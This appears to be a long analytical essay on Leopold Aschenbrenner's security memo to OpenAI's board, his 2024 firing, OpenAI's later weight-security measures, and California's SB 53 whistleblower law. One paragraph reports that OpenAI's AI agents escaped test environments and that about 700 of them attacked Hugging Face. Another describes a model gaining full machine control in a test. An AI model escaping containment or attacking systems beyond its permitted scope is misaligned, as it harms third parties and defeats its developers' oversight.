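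These measures resemble the first steps that Aschenbrenner recommended, especially limiting each secret to the people who need to know it. They would do almost nothing against distillation, which OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of, so the company was presumably worried about spies and leaks as well. A spokesperson said OpenAI was investing heavily in security because it wanted to lead the industry, and the company said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The overhaul shows that OpenAI had room to tighten its security, but it does not prove negligence in 2023, because the secrets had become more valuable since then.

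OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists protections for the weights of unreleased models. The company encrypts the weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. It also screens employees and contractors, looks for unusual activity on its systems and by default restricts what running models can send out. In August, as Astra's hacking ability became clear, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced further encryption and protection for the weights of the company's strongest models.

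If OpenAI applies all this consistently, it has dealt with much of what Saunders described. Approval by several people and a programme to detect insider threats are on RAND's list for level 3. OpenAI does not mention the special hardware or the four independent layers of level 4, though it says its list is incomplete. It also does not say which attackers its defences are meant to stop. Consistency may be a problem too. *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that researchers sometimes need exceptions to the normal rules, which OpenAI allows if other controls make up for them.

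Some of the 2026 work addresses a different danger, from OpenAI's own AI agents. Agents had escaped from test environments, and about 700 of them had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as the congressman Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to Altman. Better isolation should also make theft harder. The work has been expensive, as Aschenbrenner expected. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the company's research systems.

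AI is also making skilled attacks easier. In another test OpenAI described, Astra found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. RAND drew up its levels when only well-funded groups could find large numbers of unknown flaws. Criminals with a model like Astra might now manage attacks that RAND expected only from states, so defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer stop them.

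Level 5 is still at an early stage. The first revision of a proposed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026, three years after Aschenbrenner wrote his memo.

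## The reprimand and the firing

Almost everything publicly known about OpenAI's reaction to the memo comes from about ten minutes of Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel. He told the story backwards, beginning with the firing, but it is easier to follow in chronological order.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Within days of giving the memo to a couple of directors, Aschenbrenner learned that OpenAI's leadership was very unhappy with him. Apparently the board had "hassled" the executives about security. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says an HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

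He stayed at the company and won a promotion a few months before he left. Sutskever supported it, saying something like "We're lucky to have him." When the board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter calling on the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner did not sign, despite pressure. He thought the directors had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. He also pressed the leadership to keep OpenAI's public commitments, and questioned whether the company should partner with dictatorships to build the infrastructure for AGI.

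In spring 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a talk that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how much security AGI would need and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the November crisis. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. It had searched all his digital files from his time there, and he says it found the preparedness document during that search.

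Sharing that document was the main charge, but he says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because at first he could not remember which outsiders had received the document, which he had spent a day on more than six months earlier. He says it also disliked the way he discussed policy, and mentioned that he had told outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. It also brought up an old private message to a friendly colleague and the warning over the security memo.

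Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not been at his most diplomatic about the memo and had "ruffled some feathers" by repeatedly raising security. He also accepted that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him, and said it could reasonably have told him that they disagreed too much to continue working together.

OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. Its exit agreements became a public scandal a few weeks later, in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, had given up his shares rather than sign one, and Altman admitted that the threat to take back equity should never have been in the paperwork, according to Fortune (2024). Altman added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, meaning shares an employee has already earned. Aschenbrenner, however, had not reached his vesting cliff and had earned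 none. He acknowledged that such conditions might be more acceptable in a severance deal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, suspects that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before the cliff to gain leverage over him, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

### The preparedness document

OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. When he and others pressed the company to say what he had leaked, it named the preparedness document. He had sent it to the three outside researchers as a Google Doc from his work account, an unusual way to leak a document.

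Aschenbrenner says he checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still linked to internal slides, but the outsiders could not open the link. He describes this kind of sharing as "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to one line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and the lack of timelines for preparedness.

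Aschenbrenner replied that the dates were no secret, because the Superalignment team's public four-year goal ran to mid-2027 and Altman often said similar things publicly. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, since a research team's deadline for solving a problem is not quite the same as the date by which a company privately expects AGI. The rest of the line may have been more sensitive, because an outsider could take it to mean that OpenAI expected AGI within about four years and had no schedule for getting ready. If that was what bothered the company, the line was more embarrassing to OpenAI than useful to a competitor.

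OpenAI's argument about procedure is stronger. Aschenbrenner decided on his own what outsiders could see, and he showed he knew some of the contents were off limits when he removed the reference to the cluster. But if his colleagues were doing the same thing all the time, a first offence would normally earn a reminder or a warning. By his account, OpenAI agreed and fired him only because he already had a warning.

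### OpenAI's account

The Information first reported in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what either man had leaked. Izmailov rarely comes up in arguments about the memo, but his case helps OpenAI a little, because the company fired him too and no earlier warning to him has been reported.

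OpenAI was slow to answer the interview. It did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June, and thezvi had seen no denial more than a week after the interview. According to NDTV, OpenAI later told Business Insider that it had not dismissed Aschenbrenner over the issues he had raised internally and with the board. In July Bourgeois told the Times, in an article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that OpenAI appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said that the company disagreed with many of his later claims "about our work".

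OpenAI does not mention the HR warning or the remark about racism in any of these statements, and it does not appear to have addressed either one elsewhere. Goldman writes that the spokesperson also disputed Aschenbrenner's account of the circumstances of his departure. That could include the warning, but the words the Times quoted are only about OpenAI's work and its security. OpenAI's silence is not an admission, since employers seldom discuss disciplinary records in public.

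The only evidence for the remark is therefore Aschenbrenner's memory of one conversation. As he reports it, the remark was foolish, since governments do spy on technology companies and worrying about it is not racist. An HR employee might have had a better reason to object if the memo cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues because of their nationality. There is no sign that it did, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

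### Did the memo get him fired?

Transformer reported in its headline that Aschenbrenner "says he was fired for raising security concerns to board". Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner called the memo the real reason for his dismissal. He made a narrower claim to Patel, though he did not put it the same way each time.

Aschenbrenner began by saying that OpenAI had made it explicit that the memo was "a major reason" for his firing. He said the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. Patel asked if he meant sharing it with the board. "The warning I'd gotten for the security memo," Aschenbrenner answered. A few minutes later he said that he would not have been fired without the memo, and when Patel questioned this, he mentioned the warning again.

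Aschenbrenner claims that he got into trouble for leaking the preparedness document, and that OpenAI fired him in 2024 instead of giving him a warning because he had already received one. Many employers punish a second offence more harshly than a first. After the earlier warning, he had kept his job and been promoted.

Bourgeois's denial that his concerns led to his departure does not clearly contradict this. OpenAI could believe the denial and still accept every fact in his narrower claim if it thinks it warned him for going around management, or for how he did it, rather than for his views on security. The denial would then be accurate but misleading. Most readers will take it to mean that the memo had nothing to do with the firing, when the memo led to the warning, which led to the firing.

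The version OpenAI gave Business Insider comes closer to contradicting Aschenbrenner, because it covers issues raised with the board, but it leaves open whether the warning counted against him. OpenAI has not publicly said that it would have fired anyone who shared that document, whatever their record, and this omission is weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's account.

The real reason may also have been neither the document nor the warning. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article reports that Aschenbrenner has called his dismissal politically motivated. The Information described him as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman, and noted that the firings were among the first staff changes to become public after Altman returned to the board in March 2024. The lawyer's questions about loyalty fit this explanation. The order of events does too, because if OpenAI found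 the document only by searching his files, the document cannot have prompted the search.

But the investigators may have been looking into some other leak, which would also explain why OpenAI fired two people at once. The promotion is some evidence against a long grudge over the memo. The political explanation is plausible but has less support than his claim about the warning, which at least rests on something he says OpenAI told him directly.

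### Was it wrong to go to the board?

Patel, giving the company's side, suggested to Aschenbrenner that he had gone outside the regular chain of command. This objection has some merit. Directors who take complaints straight from staff hear one side first, and may start bypassing executives in running the company. Aschenbrenner was not a security specialist, so the directors could not assume that he had the technical details right. Circulating a memo about a company's security weaknesses is also risky. And the executives had not hidden security problems from the board, since they had told it about the early-2023 breach.

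By his account, though, he tried the chain of command first and went to the directors only after the incident that prompted the memo. He also says that whenever he raised security, people told him it was the company's top priority, but that it lost out when it required serious money or trade-offs. Boards exist to hear about this kind of problem, and OpenAI's directors had a stronger claim than most because they had a duty to the company's mission. If executives can punish employees for informing the board, the directors know only what the executives choose to tell them.

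Some other employees were also wary of approaching directors in 2023 because they feared what would happen if Altman found out they had criticised him, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). The company replied that Altman was open to different points of view. The directors who took over after the November crisis also defended him, writing in the Economist that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. They were describing how he treated them, not how the company had treated the previous board in 2023.

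On balance, Aschenbrenner was right to go to the board. A manager could fairly have told him to let the executives know first or to tone down the memo. If the formal warning was for sharing the memo, it is much harder to defend.

### How far to trust each side

Aschenbrenner is the only public source for the warning, the remark and the explanation he says OpenAI gave him, and he stood to gain from telling the story. The interview came out on the same day as *Situational Awareness*, which argues that AI labs neglect security, and helped launch his investment firm. His account of being fired after warning OpenAI was good publicity for both. Patel introduced him as a friend and did not press him very hard.

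Still, he gave specific details that OpenAI could have contradicted, and he volunteered some that made him look bad. He also turned down nearly $1 million and kept his freedom to talk, although by the time of the interview he had investors behind a new firm and could perhaps afford to give up the money.

OpenAI had at least as much reason to slant its account. On the day of the interview, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn about risks without retaliation. Admitting then that a warning over a board memo had contributed to a firing would have been very awkward. The company's account is also brief and contains almost no facts to check.

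Former colleagues' accounts do not settle the matter. Aschenbrenner said he had discussed the firing with a few dozen of them and that all reacted with "that's insane". thezvi treats this as several dozen people confirming that his conduct was normal at OpenAI, but it is only Aschenbrenner's report of what they said. The colleagues Goldman interviewed in 2025 had mixed memories of him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired how he took responsibility for a languishing idea for marking ChatGPT's output so that people could identify it. A current OpenAI researcher said anonymously that Aschenbrenner was willing to anger his superiors "to a degree I found alarming". Another former staff member called him "a bit abrasive".

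Several researchers also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard the exchange, which they said took place at a holiday party. If it happened, Aschenbrenner was less careful with secrets than he wanted OpenAI to be. Both he and Wang deny that it did, and it was not the reason for the firing.

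All this makes it easy to believe that he irritated the leadership, as he admits, but it does little to explain why OpenAI fired him. He claims that he received a warning over the memo and that the warning made his later punishment worse. Both claims are probably true, because OpenAI has had years to deny either one directly and has not. The evidence that the leak was only a pretext is much weaker.

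### What the law would do now

California has since passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which was written with employees like Aschenbrenner in mind and took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report certain dangers. Whether it would protect someone who wrote a similar memo today depends on who the writer is, what the memo says and who receives it.

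The strongest protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of model weights if it leads to death, injury or loss of property, and a developer's loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, suggests that the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but warns that a court could read it more narrowly. A researcher trying to control very capable models would have a good claim to be covered, though a company could argue that he was studying future models and had no responsibility for incidents.

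The subject of the memo is a bigger problem. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

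- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition mentions how a company stores its models, so careless protection of the weights could count. But theft by China is not on the list, so the employee would have to argue that a stolen model might later do one of the things that are. That is easier to argue about the models of 2026 than about GPT-4. The theft of algorithmic secrets, which worried Aschenbrenner more, fits the definition even less well.

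He could also report that the company was violating SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models and to follow what they publish. LawAI notes that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a violation. That law would therefore protect a memo saying that OpenAI was not following its published security measures, but not, at least on this ground, a memo saying that OpenAI followed them and they were too weak to stop China. The general law already existed in 2023, but it covered only reports of illegal conduct, and weak security is not necessarily illegal.

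The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not name directors, though a court might well decide that a board has authority over everyone in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. This gives employees part of what the June 2024 open letter asked for, though an employee who had spent months complaining about security might not stay anonymous for long.

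If the memo were protected, Aschenbrenner's narrow claim would be enough to shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. He would have to show only that the memo was a "contributing factor" in his punishment. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons, in this case the preparedness document alone. That is the opposite of what he says it told him. LawAI points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

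The preparedness document would get no such protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one.

He was commenting on a newer case. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, an outside group, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *Controversy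 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, much as Aschenbrenner had. OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations by all three. Unlike Aschenbrenner, none of them is known to have been warned earlier or to have gone to the board before being fired, and Korbak was dealing with an organisation that OpenAI itself had invited in.
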